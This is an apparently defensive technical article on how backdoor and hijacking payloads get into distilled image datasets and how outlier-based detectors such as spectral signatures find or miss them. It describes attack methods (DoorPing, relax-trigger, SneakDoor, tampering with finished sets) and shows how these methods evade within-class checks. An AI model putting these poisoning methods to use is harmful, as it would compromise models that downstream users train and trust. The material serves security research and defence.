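# Detecting Poisoned Samples in Distilled Datasets

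## Distilled datasets and the task of checking them

Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, compresses a large labelled training dataset into a very small synthetic one, often with one, ten or fifty images per class, that trains a model almost as well as the full set. Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced the idea in *Dataset Distillation* (2018), where they compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images, one for each digit.

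Such sets save storage and training time and are easy to share, but they are hard to inspect. An optimiser usually sets the pixels of a distilled sample (one synthetic training example), so there is often no original photograph to compare it with, and the picture may look like coloured noise even when nobody has tampered with it. Whoever makes or alters the set can exploit this to hide a backdoor in it, or a second task that the user's model learns along with the intended one. Most detectors of poisoned training data come from work on large sets of ordinary images, so a user with a hundred distilled images has to find out which detectors still work.

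### What goes in and what comes out

Dataset distillation turns a labelled training set into a much smaller set of labelled images, which a user can feed to a training program in place of the original. In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) reduced CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, to 100 images, ten per class. A small convolutional network trained on those 100 images classified 65.3% of the test photographs correctly, against 84.8% for the same kind of network trained on all 50,000. Accuracy was 46.3% with one image per class and 71.6% with fifty.

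"Almost as well" overstates how close the results are. The fairer comparison is with 100 real photographs picked at random, which gave only 26.0% accuracy in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020). The older approach of picking real examples, called coreset selection, leaves each chosen example unchanged. Distillation can fit more information into the same number of images because it edits them.

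The task has two levels, one inside the other. Write $T$ for the real training set, $S$ for the synthetic set, $\theta$ for the weights of a network, and $L_T$ and $L_S$ for the network's average error (its loss) on each set. In slightly different symbols, Lei and Tao (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation*, state the problem as

$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S}\,L_T(\theta_S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L_S(\theta)$$

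The inner level trains a network on the synthetic images in the ordinary way. The outer level tests that network on the real data and changes the synthetic pixels to reduce the error. To compute which way to change a pixel, the algorithm has to trace that pixel's effect back through every step of the inner training, which takes a lot of memory and time.

Wang and colleagues first used a single training step from fixed starting weights as the inner level. The resulting images often looked like random noise and did not work well from other starting weights, so they then averaged over many random starts. They also showed that, for linear regression with $D$ input features, a distilled set needs at least $D$ samples if one training step is to reach the best solution from every possible start. Real images have thousands of dimensions, so a handful of distilled images probably cannot serve all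 networks, though it can serve a family of similar ones.

### The main methods

Gradient matching replaces the nested loop with a local comparison. The method of Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen runs a batch of real images and a batch of synthetic images of the same class through one network. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which training would push the weights, and it then alters the synthetic pixels so that the two gradients agree:

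$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t}D\big(\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t),\,\nabla_\theta L_T(\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

The distance $D$ is computed layer by layer and grows with the angle between the gradients. Between updates to the synthetic set, the network trains on it for a few steps. The procedure repeats from many random initial weights $\theta_0$. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, the method reached 44.9% accuracy.

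Small mismatches at single steps can add up over a long training run. Trajectory matching, the method behind the 65.3% above, compares longer stretches instead. Cazenavette and colleagues first trained many networks on the real data and saved their weights after every pass. The algorithm starts a new network from one of these saved points, $\theta^*_t$, trains it for $N$ steps on the distilled images, and measures how far it ends from the point that the original network reached after a much larger number $M$ of steps on real data:

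$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\lVert\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the distance the original network's weights moved. Without it, the late stages of training, when the weights hardly move, would contribute almost nothing.

Distribution matching distils a dataset without training a network. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, used networks with random weights to turn each image into a feature vector, the list of numbers that an inner layer assigns to it. For each class, they then adjusted the synthetic images to bring their average feature vector closer to that of the real images. Making 500 CIFAR-10 images this way was 45 times faster than with the best earlier method, which took 15 hours on a graphics processor. Because the objective constrains only the class average, a single synthetic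 image can lie some distance from every real one as long as the other synthetic images offset it. This matters for any detector that looks for outliers.

A more recent family of methods joins realistic patches into images and attaches soft labels, which give a probability for every class instead of naming just one. *On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset* (2023) introduces RDED, which crops each candidate photograph at random into five patches. A classifier trained beforehand scores every patch by how easily it recognises the right class, and RDED keeps the best patch from each photograph. It joins several of these into one image, then crops that image again and stores a soft label for each region. *FocusDD* (2025) refines this method by combining three patches with one small copy of a whole image, which preserves some background. The resulting images look far more like photographs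 than the optimised ones do, but much of what the user's model learns comes from the labels, and checking only the images will miss it.

Soft labels also make dataset distillation harder to distinguish from knowledge distillation. Knowledge distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, while dataset distillation shrinks the data and leaves the choice of model to the user. *Label-Augmented Dataset Distillation* (2024) objects that RDED, as its designers evaluated it, is closer to knowledge distillation, because a teacher model keeps labelling an unlimited stream of altered images while the user's model trains. The objection is fair, and it also matters for security, because a user who trains this way has to trust the teacher model as well as the images.

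All of these methods reproduce what a network would learn from the source data, and none has a term in its objective that separates the intended task from anything else in the data.

### Backdoors and hijacking

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Model hijacking needs no trigger. The model learns from poisoned data to perform a second task chosen by the attacker, who then uses it by submitting inputs for that task. Salem and colleagues introduced model hijacking in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021), and Shi, Chen and colleagues applied it to distilled datasets in *Osmosis Distillation* (2026).

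Suppose that a company trains a model to sort photographs into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and an attacker wants to use it to read handwritten digits for free. The attacker pairs each class with a digit in advance, for example "cat" with 3. When the attacker submits a picture of a handwritten 3, the hijacked model answers "cat", which the attacker reads as 3. The company may not notice, because the model still labels photographs of cats correctly. According to Shi and colleagues, the victim pays for the attacker's computation and may be legally liable if the hidden task is illicit.

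Payload here means either the backdoor or the second task. Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well a payload works. Clean accuracy, which some papers call utility, is accuracy on ordinary test inputs for the original task. The attack success rate for a backdoor is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label, and for hijacking it is accuracy on the attacker's task. An attacker wants both to be high, because a visible drop in clean accuracy would prompt the user to look for a cause.

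*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how to read clean accuracy and attack success rate together. The study distilled CIFAR-10 into 100 images with the 2018 method and trained an AlexNet network on the result. Clean accuracy was 64.9% without an attack and 63.5% with the stronger of the two attacks tested, which had a 100% success rate. A user who never saw the clean version would have no reason to find 63.5% suspicious. The attack success rate should also be compared with a baseline, because across the study's experiments on ten-class datasets, models trained on clean distilled sets still gave the attacker's label to between 4% and 12% of triggered inputs through ordinary error.

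### Who can poison a distilled set

Wang and colleagues, who introduced dataset distillation in 2018, also showed that the same optimisation, given a malicious objective, produces images that make a network misclassify one category after a single training step. This attack is crude because any test reveals the damage. Later threat models concern payloads that do not reduce accuracy on clean data, and they differ in who the attacker is.

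Liu and colleagues consider a distillation service. Distillation is expensive, so a customer may upload a dataset for the service to shrink, or may buy a ready-made distilled set instead of licensing millions of images. The service controls only the distillation. It need not choose the source data, and it has no control over how the customer later trains a model.

Shi and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a distilled set on an open platform and waits for someone to download it. The victim uses the set to fine-tune a model already trained on other data. The attacker chooses the source data and the distillation algorithm but does not know the victim's model architecture or training method, so the payload has to work across different networks.

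An attacker might also alter an honest set on its way to the user, for instance by replacing the file on a mirror site. A cryptographic checksum, published through a channel the attacker does not control, lets the user detect any such change without inspecting the images, but it does not help when the maker is the attacker. Tampering after distillation is also harder than it sounds. When Liu and colleagues poisoned one image in a finished distilled set of 100 CIFAR-10 images in the conventional way, the attack success rate was 15.2%, little above the baseline. This is a weak test, though, because someone able to replace the file could change many images or swap in a set distilled from poisoned data.

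### What a checker has, and where to look

How a user can check a distilled dataset depends on what else they have. With the suspect set alone, they can only compare its samples with each other, which helps if most are clean and the poisoned ones stand out. A trusted sample of real data, usually called reference data, gives them an outside standard, but clean distilled images may also differ from real photographs, so a difference alone is weak evidence of poisoning. A distilled set known to be clean, made from the same data by the same method, would be a far better standard, but it is the resource a user is least likely to have, because someone who could make it would not need the suspect set. A user can also check the set with a trained model. The model may come from trusted data, or the user can train one on the suspect set itself, which takes little compute with so few images but produces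 a model that may carry the payload.

These resources depend on the threat model. A customer who uploaded a dataset to a distillation service still has the originals, and someone who downloads a distilled version of a public benchmark can usually download the original benchmark too. Someone who bought a distilled set to avoid paying for the originals does not have them.

Defenders can check for an attack at three stages. Before training, a data check examines the images and labels. After training, a model check looks for signs of a payload in the network's weights or behaviour. Once the model is in use, an input check is meant to stop the query that would set off the payload. For a backdoor, this means spotting triggers. A hijacking query contains no trigger, so the check has to recognise that the input belongs to another task. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested nine existing defences across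 three levels and reported that none effectively stopped their attacks. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, a survey by Liu and Du (2025), still listed vulnerability to backdoors among the field's open problems.

A check can either filter the data, by scoring each sample and removing the suspicious ones, or accept or reject the whole set. Filtering suits a dataset of 50,000 photographs, because losing a few hundred clean ones does little harm. In a distilled set with ten images per class, each deletion removes a tenth of the training data for that class. Filtering also works only if some of the samples are clean. If an attacker poisoned the data before distillation, the optimiser may have spread the payload over many samples, and rejecting the set may be the only useful response.

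### Measuring a detector

Suppose a distilled set has 100 images, of which 10 are poisoned and 90 are clean. A detector gives each image a suspicion score and flags every image above a threshold. If it flags 8 poisoned images and 9 clean ones, its true positive rate (the share of poisoned images it flags) is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate (the share of clean images it flags) is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Even with these fairly good rates, more than half of the 17 flagged images are clean. The rates are also coarse, since flagging one more or one fewer poisoned image changes the true positive rate by ten percentage points.

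Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one poisoned and one clean image. If eight of the poisoned images each outscore 85 clean ones, and the other two each outscore 45, the detector ranks 8 × 85 + 2 × 45 = 770 pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 770/900, about 0.86. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

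AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold. But a user still has to choose a threshold without knowing which images are poisoned, so a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable filter. When a detector judges whole sets, the true positive rate is the share of poisoned sets it rejects. An experimenter needs many poisoned and many clean sets to estimate this rate, because a hundred images from one set count as a single case.

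## How a payload gets into distilled samples

An attacker can poison the real data before distillation, steer the optimisation while it runs, or edit the synthetic images afterwards. The choice matters for detection because it determines how many distilled samples carry the payload and how much they differ from clean ones.

### Poisoning the source data

The simplest backdoor attack does not change the distillation algorithm. In NaiveAttack, Liu and colleagues put a small white square in the corner of 1% of the real training images, relabeled those images as a target class, and distilled the whole dataset as usual. If the square survives distillation, a network trained on the synthetic images will assign the target class to any image with the square.

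The backdoor seldom survived distillation in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They tested every combination of two distillation methods (the 2018 method and gradient matching), two networks and four image datasets, 16 in all, with ten images per class. In 11 of them, fewer than 14% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label, hardly more than the 4% to 12% baseline for clean models. The other five success rates ranged from 33% to 80%, and four of those five came from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

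Liu and colleagues suggest that the compression loses the trigger, and that the optimiser may treat it as noise. This is plausible, since a pattern in 1% of the source images contributes little to the error the optimiser reduces, and a hundred synthetic images have little room for minor features. In *InkDrop*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reran NaiveAttack on five datasets with distribution matching and two methods derived from it, keeping fifty images per class. Its success rate stayed between 4% and 12%, which also suggests that the trigger is lost.

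Such results fit a belief that distillation removes backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (Chung, Chou and colleagues, 2023) starts from earlier studies in which distillation counteracted backdoors already in the source data. *Poisoned Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) also reports that people had considered distilled datasets resistant to backdoors.

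The belief is false in general, and even NaiveAttack refutes it. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the white square from 2×2 to 4×4 pixels, the attack's success rate on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) rose from 10% to 93% with AlexNet and the 2018 method, while clean accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. On STL-10 (photographs of objects), the success rate reached 99% once half of the source images were poisoned. Anyone who looked through those source images would notice that every second one had a white square and a wrong label, but a user who receives only the distilled version never sees them.

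NaiveAttack also describes a case in which an honest distiller uses data that someone else has already poisoned. Distillation may well remove the trigger in this case, but nobody can rely on that without knowing how strong the trigger was.

Where a surviving trigger ends up probably depends on the distillation method. Gradient matching and distribution matching compare real and synthetic images class by class. Since all the poisoned photographs carry the target label, these methods should push the trigger into the synthetic images of the target class. The 2018 method adjusts all the synthetic images together to reduce the error on the whole real dataset, so any of them could absorb part of the trigger. Liu and colleagues could not make out the square in the distilled images, so visual inspection does not show where the trigger went.

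### Updating the trigger during distillation

DoorPing, the second attack by Liu and colleagues, replaces the fixed white square with a patch tuned to the network that the distillation algorithm uses. In every round of distillation, the attacker adjusts the patch until it strongly activates a chosen neuron near the network's output. The attacker then puts the new patch on a random 1% of the real images and lets the algorithm update the synthetic images. Because the attacker updates the patch as the network changes, the synthetic images keep absorbing a pattern that the network already responds to.

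With ten images per class, DoorPing exceeded 95% success in 14 of the same 16 combinations. The two exceptions, 81% on STL-10 and 69% on SVHN, both used AlexNet and gradient matching. Their results varied a good deal between runs. The abstract's claim of success close to 100% in all cases does not hold for these two. On CIFAR-100, every success rate was above 90%. Clean accuracy stayed near that of a clean model throughout.

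With one image per class, DoorPing's success rate dropped to between 9% and 28% for gradient matching but remained above 99% for the 2018 method. A very small set therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though some methods seem unable to fit both a class and a trigger into a single image.

DoorPing also failed in many cases where the user trained a different architecture from the one used for distillation. Some of these failures are uninformative because the model didn't learn the ordinary task either. For example, AlexNet trained on a CIFAR-10 set distilled with a small convolutional network (ConvNet) and the 2018 method had an attack success rate of 0%, but its clean accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. A more informative failure came from a Fashion-MNIST set distilled with AlexNet and gradient matching. A ConvNet trained on it reached 68% clean accuracy, but the attack succeeded only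 24% of the time, so the backdoor transferred much less well than the ordinary task.

Switching architecture is still a poor defence. When Liu and colleagues distilled with ConvNet and gradient matching, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs in both AlexNet and VGG11, a deeper convolutional network, on all four datasets. For the same reason, a clean result from one network trained on a suspect set does not show that every other network trained on it would be clean.

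The distillation method also matters, though how much is unclear. In *SNEAKDOOR*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reran DoorPing on CIFAR-10 with fifty images per class. It succeeded about 99% of the time or more with three distillation methods, but only 16.5% with a fourth, an improved form of distribution matching. On STL-10 with gradient matching, they obtained 22.7%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 99.8% for a ConvNet and the same number of images. The paper proposes a rival attack, and its rerun may not match the original set-up exactly. Such a wide gap between the two STL-10 results is a reason not to rely on any single success rate in this literature.

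Because the patch keeps changing, DoorPing leaves the attacker with many usable triggers. In one 400-round CIFAR-10 experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the final images and found that a patch from round 10 still worked on every input. A defender who recovers and blocks one trigger has therefore probably left others usable. The distilled images look much like clean ones, but the patches likely produce unusually strong activations in the trained model, which a check after training can look for.

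### Why some triggers survive

DoorPing works by trial and adjustment and does not explain what makes a trigger survive. Chung and colleagues looked for an explanation by studying kernel inducing points, a distillation method simple enough to analyse. It replaces the network with kernel regression, which predicts an input's label from its similarity to each training sample, as measured by a function called the kernel. A formula gives the best weights for those similarities, so the inner level of the distillation problem needs no training loop.

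Suppose that the source data $\tilde D$ combine $N_A$ clean samples with $N_B$ triggered ones. Let $f_{\tilde D}$ be the model fitted to all of this data and $f_S$ the model fitted to a small synthetic set $S$, with $S^*$ the distilled set. Let $D$ be either the clean part or the triggered part, with $N$ samples. Up to a constant, the analysis bounds the average squared error on $D$ as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\lVert f_{S^*}(x)-y\rVert^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{N_A+N_B}{N}\Big[\min_S\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D}\lVert f_S(x)-f_{\tilde D}(x)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D}\lVert f_{\tilde D}(x)-y\rVert^2\Big]$$

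The first term inside the brackets is the projection loss, the information lost in compression. Even the best small set may not reproduce everything a model learned from the full data. Chung and colleagues compare this to summarising a 10,000-word article in 100 words, where a simple article loses less than a complicated one.

The second term, the conflict loss, exists before any compression. It measures how badly a model trained on the full mixture fits the labels, and it is large when the clean and triggered samples contradict each other. In the paper's example, dogs have label 0 and cats have label 1 in the clean data, but the labels are swapped in the malicious data, so no model can fit both. A trigger that is easy to tell apart from ordinary image content reduces the conflict, because the model can learn one rule for images with the trigger and another for images without it.

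The fraction in front of the brackets helps explain why NaiveAttack is weak. If 1% of the samples are triggered, this fraction is about 1 for the clean part and 100 for the triggered part. The average error over the whole mixture can therefore be small despite complete failure on the triggered inputs.

Both terms concern the samples in the source data. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on those samples and the error on inputs the attacker submits later. A larger trigger covers more of each image, which makes triggered inputs more alike and so reduces the bound on their generalisation gap.

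Chung and colleagues derived two triggers from the analysis. The first, simple-trigger, reduces only the generalisation gap, by enlarging a white square until it fills the image. On CIFAR-10 distilled to 100 images, the attack's success rate rose from 66% with a 2×2 square to 100% with a 32×32 one, and clean accuracy stayed within about a point of the 42.6% measured without a trigger. The result supports the theory, but the trigger is not much of a threat on its own because, at full size, it turns every input into the same white image, which an input check could reject without any knowledge of the attack.

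Relax-trigger spreads a partly transparent pattern over the whole image. The original picture remains visible, so the inputs still differ from each other and the generalisation gap cannot vanish. To compensate, the attacker optimises the pattern to lower the conflict loss and the projection loss, using a clean distilled set as the reference for compression. The attack worked on 100% of triggered inputs for CIFAR-10, compared with 76% for plain white at the same transparency. On GTSRB, a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, the figures were 95% and 63%. Relax-trigger also takes less computation than DoorPing because the attacker does not have to redo the trigger in every round.

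Relax-trigger's optimisation criterion is a problem for detectors because it favours patterns that let the poisoned data compress into something close to a clean distilled set. If the optimisation succeeds, comparing the two sets should reveal little.

The theory covers only kernel inducing points, and the small triggers did not transfer well to a deeper network. When Chung and colleagues trained ResNet on the CIFAR-10 images poisoned with simple-trigger, squares of up to 8×8 pixels succeeded between 13% and 25% of the time. The 16×16 and 32×32 squares succeeded 81% and 100% of the time, but clean accuracy was below 30% in every case. Relax-trigger did better outside its original setting. When Yang and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10 for the SneakDoor paper, it succeeded 100% of the time with three of four other distillation methods and 52% of the time with the improved form of distribution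 matching, with which DoorPing had also failed.

### Tampering with a finished set

NaiveAttack, DoorPing and the two kernel triggers all require the source data. *Dark Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of *Poisoned Distillation*, describes an attack that requires only the finished distilled dataset. The attacker intercepts the clean dataset, changes it and passes it on, without seeing any real training images or knowing which distillation method the maker used.

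The trigger must later work on real photographs, so the attacker trains a network on the distilled set and works backwards from it to generate images that the network confidently assigns to each class. These images look nothing like photographs, but they are close to real images in feature space. The attacker adds the trigger to these stand-ins, then adjusts the distilled images so that a network trained on them learns to respond to it. A second objective keeps the direction of training close to what the original images would have produced, so that performance on the ordinary task drops less.

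In some settings the whole procedure took less than a minute. The success rate was close to 100% for CIFAR-10 sets from four distillation methods when the user trained a ConvNet. Liu and colleagues' earlier failure to backdoor a finished set by poisoning a single image is therefore not evidence that finished sets resist attack.

The attack's results vary more than the paper's claim of effectiveness across architectures suggests. On CIFAR-10 distilled by gradient matching to ten images per class, the attack's average success rate against AlexNet trained for 100 passes over the data was 41%, with an equally large standard deviation, so some runs must have failed almost completely. When the attacker prepared the attack with AlexNet instead of ConvNet, average success across three distillation methods was between 18% and 23%.

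The attack causes a large loss of clean accuracy on distilled sets with more images per class, although Yang, Yan and colleagues call the loss acceptable. With CIFAR-10 distilled to fifty images per class by distribution matching, a ConvNet's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 35.3%. With trajectory matching and ten images per class, it fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. The loss was only two points with gradient matching and one image per class, where accuracy was already poor. A user who knows what accuracy the clean set should give has a good chance of noticing the larger losses, which may be this attack's most useful trace apart from the altered file itself.

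The optimisation updates the distilled set as a whole, so any image may carry part of the payload. The changes look slight when compared with the originals, and a user without the originals is unlikely to see them.

Distillation often removes a weak, fixed trigger that the attacker has not adapted to the process, but it does not reliably remove a strong one. It preserves a trigger optimised along with the synthetic images, and it gives no protection against tampering after the finished set leaves its maker.

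### Faint triggers that depend on the input

DoorPing adds the same patch to every input, and relax-trigger adds the same overlay. SneakDoor and InkDrop, both published in March 2026 by largely the same group of researchers, instead use a small generator network to produce a faint change fitted to each image. Triggered inputs therefore don't necessarily share a pattern that a defender could cut out and search for.

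Both attacks exploit existing confusion between classes. In *SNEAKDOOR*, Yang and colleagues train a stand-in model, find the pair of classes it mixes up most often, and train the generator to push images of the source class over the boundary into the target class. In *InkDrop*, Yang and colleagues choose a target class first, then find the source class closest to it and select the images in that class that the model already nearly classifies as the target. Small changes are enough to get these images misclassified, and extra terms in the generator's objective keep the changes small and hard to see.

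The attacker then adds some of the altered source images to the real images of the target class, under the target label, and distils the target class from this mixture. The other classes are distilled from clean data. In a ten-class set with fifty images per class, the payload is therefore limited to the target class's 50 of the 500 synthetic images, but all 50 may carry some of it. This breaks the assumption behind detectors that look for a few odd samples among many normal ones of the same class, though a detector can still compare classes with each other.

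With fifty images per class, SneakDoor succeeded on 97.3% to 100% of triggered inputs across five datasets and four distillation methods. InkDrop succeeded on 93.3% to 100% across five datasets and three methods, and it usually reduced clean accuracy only modestly. On CIFAR-10 with distribution matching, a model trained on the InkDrop set reached 62.2% clean accuracy, about a point below one trained on a NaiveAttack set. NaiveAttack had failed there, so the model trained on its set is a fair substitute for a clean model. On Fashion-MNIST with the improved form of distribution matching, the difference was 4.5 points.

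SneakDoor's triggers are much fainter than a fixed pattern, but they are not invisible. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, its triggered CIFAR-10 images scored 0.66 against their originals, while images with a fixed pattern scored 0.08. Part of the improvement came from choosing the class pair well, since the score fell to 0.13 when Yang and colleagues used an arbitrary pair.

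SneakDoor was also weaker across architectures. Yang and colleagues tested 36 combinations of dataset, distillation method and user's network, and the attack did noticeably worse with gradient matching than with the other methods. Without gradient matching, its success rate was at least 90% in 21 of 27 combinations. They attribute the difference to the poor quality of gradient-matched data, but that explanation seems incomplete. In one gradient-matching case on CIFAR-10, an AlexNet variant kept 42.6% clean accuracy but the backdoor never worked, so the data had preserved the ordinary task and lost only the trigger.

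Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SneakDoor needs a fairly high poisoned fraction to work best, and they give theorems that bound how far the poisoned set can move from a clean one. The synthetic images of the target class must still carry some information about the source class, so they probably shift towards it in feature space. This shift may be hard to detect because the attacker picks two classes that models already confuse, and clean images of such classes lie close together.

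### Hijacking samples

Hijacking requires the model to learn a second task rather than a response to one trigger. Salem and colleagues hid the second task with a network called the Camouflager, which combines an image from the original task with one from the attacker's task to make a hijacking sample.

Two losses shape the Camouflager's output. The visual loss penalises differences in appearance from the original-task image, so the sample looks as though it belongs in the dataset. The semantic loss penalises differences between the sample's features and those of the attacker's image, as computed by a separate network. In the example where "cat" stands for 3, the Camouflager combines a photograph of a cat with a handwritten 3 to produce a picture that looks like the cat but has features close to those of the 3. The attacker labels it "cat", so a person checking the image against its label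 finds nothing wrong. A model trained on many such samples learns to connect the features of a 3 with the answer "cat", and will then give that answer for an undisguised 3.

The losses conflict because an image identical to the cat would also have the cat's features. A hijacking sample should therefore show some mismatch between its appearance and its position in feature space. Testing for that mismatch is promising in a dataset of ordinary photographs. The test is weaker on distilled images because clean ones also combine an odd appearance with features useful to a network.

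The Camouflager works on ordinary training sets, where the attacker can spread the second task across many images. In *Osmosis Distillation* (March 2026), Shi and colleagues distil hijacking samples so that a few synthetic images carry both tasks. With fifty images per class, they report attack success above 96% on ten-class tasks and above 64% on 100-class tasks. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.52 percentage points of a clean model's.

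Guessing would give 10% on a ten-class task and 1% on a 100-class task, so 64% is a considerable success, although a model trained openly for the same task would be a fairer comparison. The small loss of clean accuracy matters more to a defender. A user could easily attribute a loss of 1.5 points to random initialization, but a drop of 19 points, like the worst in *Dark Distillation*, would need an explanation.

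Chung and colleagues' kernel analysis covers triggers, but its terms suggest why two tasks can fit into one small set. Handwritten digits and colour photographs look so different that a model can learn separate rules for them, which should keep the conflict loss low. The projection loss remains because the same few images have to hold more information, and this loss probably grows with the number of classes in the second task.

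A backdoor with one target class can leave the other classes clean, but hijacking usually affects more than one class because the attacker maps each class of the second task to a different label from the original task. If the second task has as many classes as the original, every class in the distilled set may carry part of the payload, leaving a checker with no clean class for comparison.

### Access, affected samples and traces

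The studies rarely measured the traces directly, so the last column lists the traces expected from each attack's design. "Control of distillation" means the attacker runs or modifies the distillation process.

| Attack | Access needed | Samples affected | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaiveAttack | Source data | Mostly the target class when the method works class by class, otherwise possibly all | Often none, because distillation loses the trigger |
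| DoorPing | Source data and control of distillation | As for NaiveAttack | Unusually strong activations in the trained model, with several working triggers |
| Simple-trigger | Source data | Possibly all | Conspicuous inputs when the attacker uses the backdoor |
| Relax-trigger | Source data and a clean distilled set made from them | Possibly all | A transparent overlay on triggered inputs, with distilled images close to clean ones |
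| Poisoned Distillation (preprint: Dark Distillation) | The finished distilled set | Possibly all | A changed file and often a clear loss of clean accuracy |
| SneakDoor | Source data and control of distillation | Target class | Target-class samples that lean towards a class models already confuse with it |
| InkDrop | Source data and control of distillation | Target class | As for SneakDoor, with a small loss of clean accuracy in some settings |
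| Camouflager | Part of the user's ordinary training data | The added hijacking samples, in any class that stands for one of the attacker's | Features that do not match the image's appearance |
| Osmosis Distillation | Source data and control of distillation | Possibly every class | As for the Camouflager, but harder to separate from the oddities of clean distilled images |

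## Outlier scores computed within the dataset

The simplest detectors need only the suspect set. They score each sample by how unusual it is within its class and remove the highest-scoring samples. This approach assumes that most of the class is clean.

These detectors usually compare feature vectors rather than pixels. A network trained on the suspect set can compute these vectors. Detection is easier if that network learns the payload, because a network that responds to a trigger tends to give triggered images distinctive features.

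### Distance to the centre and to the neighbours

The most direct score is the distance from a sample's feature vector to the average vector of its class. It gives every direction in feature space the same weight, so ordinary variation in hundreds of directions can hide a consistent shift in one. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) examined a closely related quantity, the length of the feature vectors, for 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The lengths differed somewhat between the two groups, but they overlapped too much to set a usable threshold.

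A nearest-neighbour check scores a sample by its distance to the closest other samples in its class, or to the $k$-th closest. It finds isolated samples but can miss poisoned images that share a trigger, because these often lie close together in feature space. Raising $k$ helps only once $k$ reaches the number of poisoned samples.

Another version of the check uses labels. It flags a sample if most of its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset have a different label. This suits the classic backdoor, in which an image of a car with a trigger is labelled "cat" but may still lie near other cars. With one distilled image per class, though, every neighbour has a different label, so the check flags every sample. With ten per class, a few unusual but clean images can determine whether a sample is flagged.

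### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues start from what training does to a trigger. Because the trigger alone predicts the label, a network gains by responding to it strongly, and this response should push all the poisoned images of a class in a common direction. Their method looks for that direction:

1. Train a network on the suspect set and record the feature vector $h_i$ of each sample in a class, taken from a late layer.
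2. Subtract the class mean $\bar h$ from every vector.
3. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$, the direction in which the class varies most.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples that the user expects.

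The user repeats steps 1 to 5 for every class, using the same network each time, and then trains a new network on the remaining samples. The method therefore removes samples from clean classes too, and the user must guess how many samples are poisoned.

### An example with ten feature vectors

Suppose a class has ten samples and the network gives each one two features. Nine clean samples form a square grid, with both coordinates equal to −1, 0 or 1. One poisoned sample lies at (10, 0). The class mean is (1, 0), and the class varies most along the horizontal axis. The poisoned sample's projection is 9, so its score is 81, while no clean sample scores above 4. The simpler checks work too, since the poisoned sample lies 9 units from its nearest neighbour and every clean sample has a neighbour 1 unit away.

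Now suppose that five samples are clean and five are poisoned. The clean ones lie at (−5, −2), (−5, −1), (−5, 0), (−5, 1) and (−5, 2), and the poisoned ones are their mirror images at +5. The mean is (0, 0), and the top direction is again horizontal, which is the direction that separates the groups. But every sample lies 5 units from the mean in that direction, so all ten scores are 25. Distances to the centre and to the nearest neighbour do not separate the groups either. A clustering method could split the class in two, but it would still have to identify which half was poisoned.

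If one clean sample becomes poisoned and moves from (−5, 0) to (5, 0), the mean moves to (1, 0). The six poisoned samples now score 16 and the four clean ones score 36, so the filter removes clean samples first.

Finally, take any ten clean vectors and let the payload add the same shift $s$ to all of them. The mean also moves by $s$, and

$$(h_i+s)-(\bar h+s)=h_i-\bar h$$

The attack leaves the centred vectors, the scores and the distances between samples unchanged. No method that compares only the samples of this class can detect the shift, however large it is.

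The first three cases follow one formula. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned fraction of the class and $\delta$ the gap between the clean and poisoned means along $v$. The average scores are

$$\bar\tau_{\text{clean}}=\varepsilon^2\delta^2+s_c^2,\qquad \bar\tau_{\text{poisoned}}=(1-\varepsilon)^2\delta^2+s_p^2$$

where $s_c^2$ and $s_p^2$ are the variances within each group in that direction. With few poisoned samples, their average score is much higher. At one half, the gap contributes equally to both averages, and only the spread within each group can make them differ. Above one half, the gap raises the clean average more.

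### When the scores separate the groups

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the method works. Let the clean and poisoned feature vectors have means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, let neither group have variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and let $\varepsilon$ be below one half. The scores separate the groups if

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\;\geq\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Separation means that some threshold on the projection leaves less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side.

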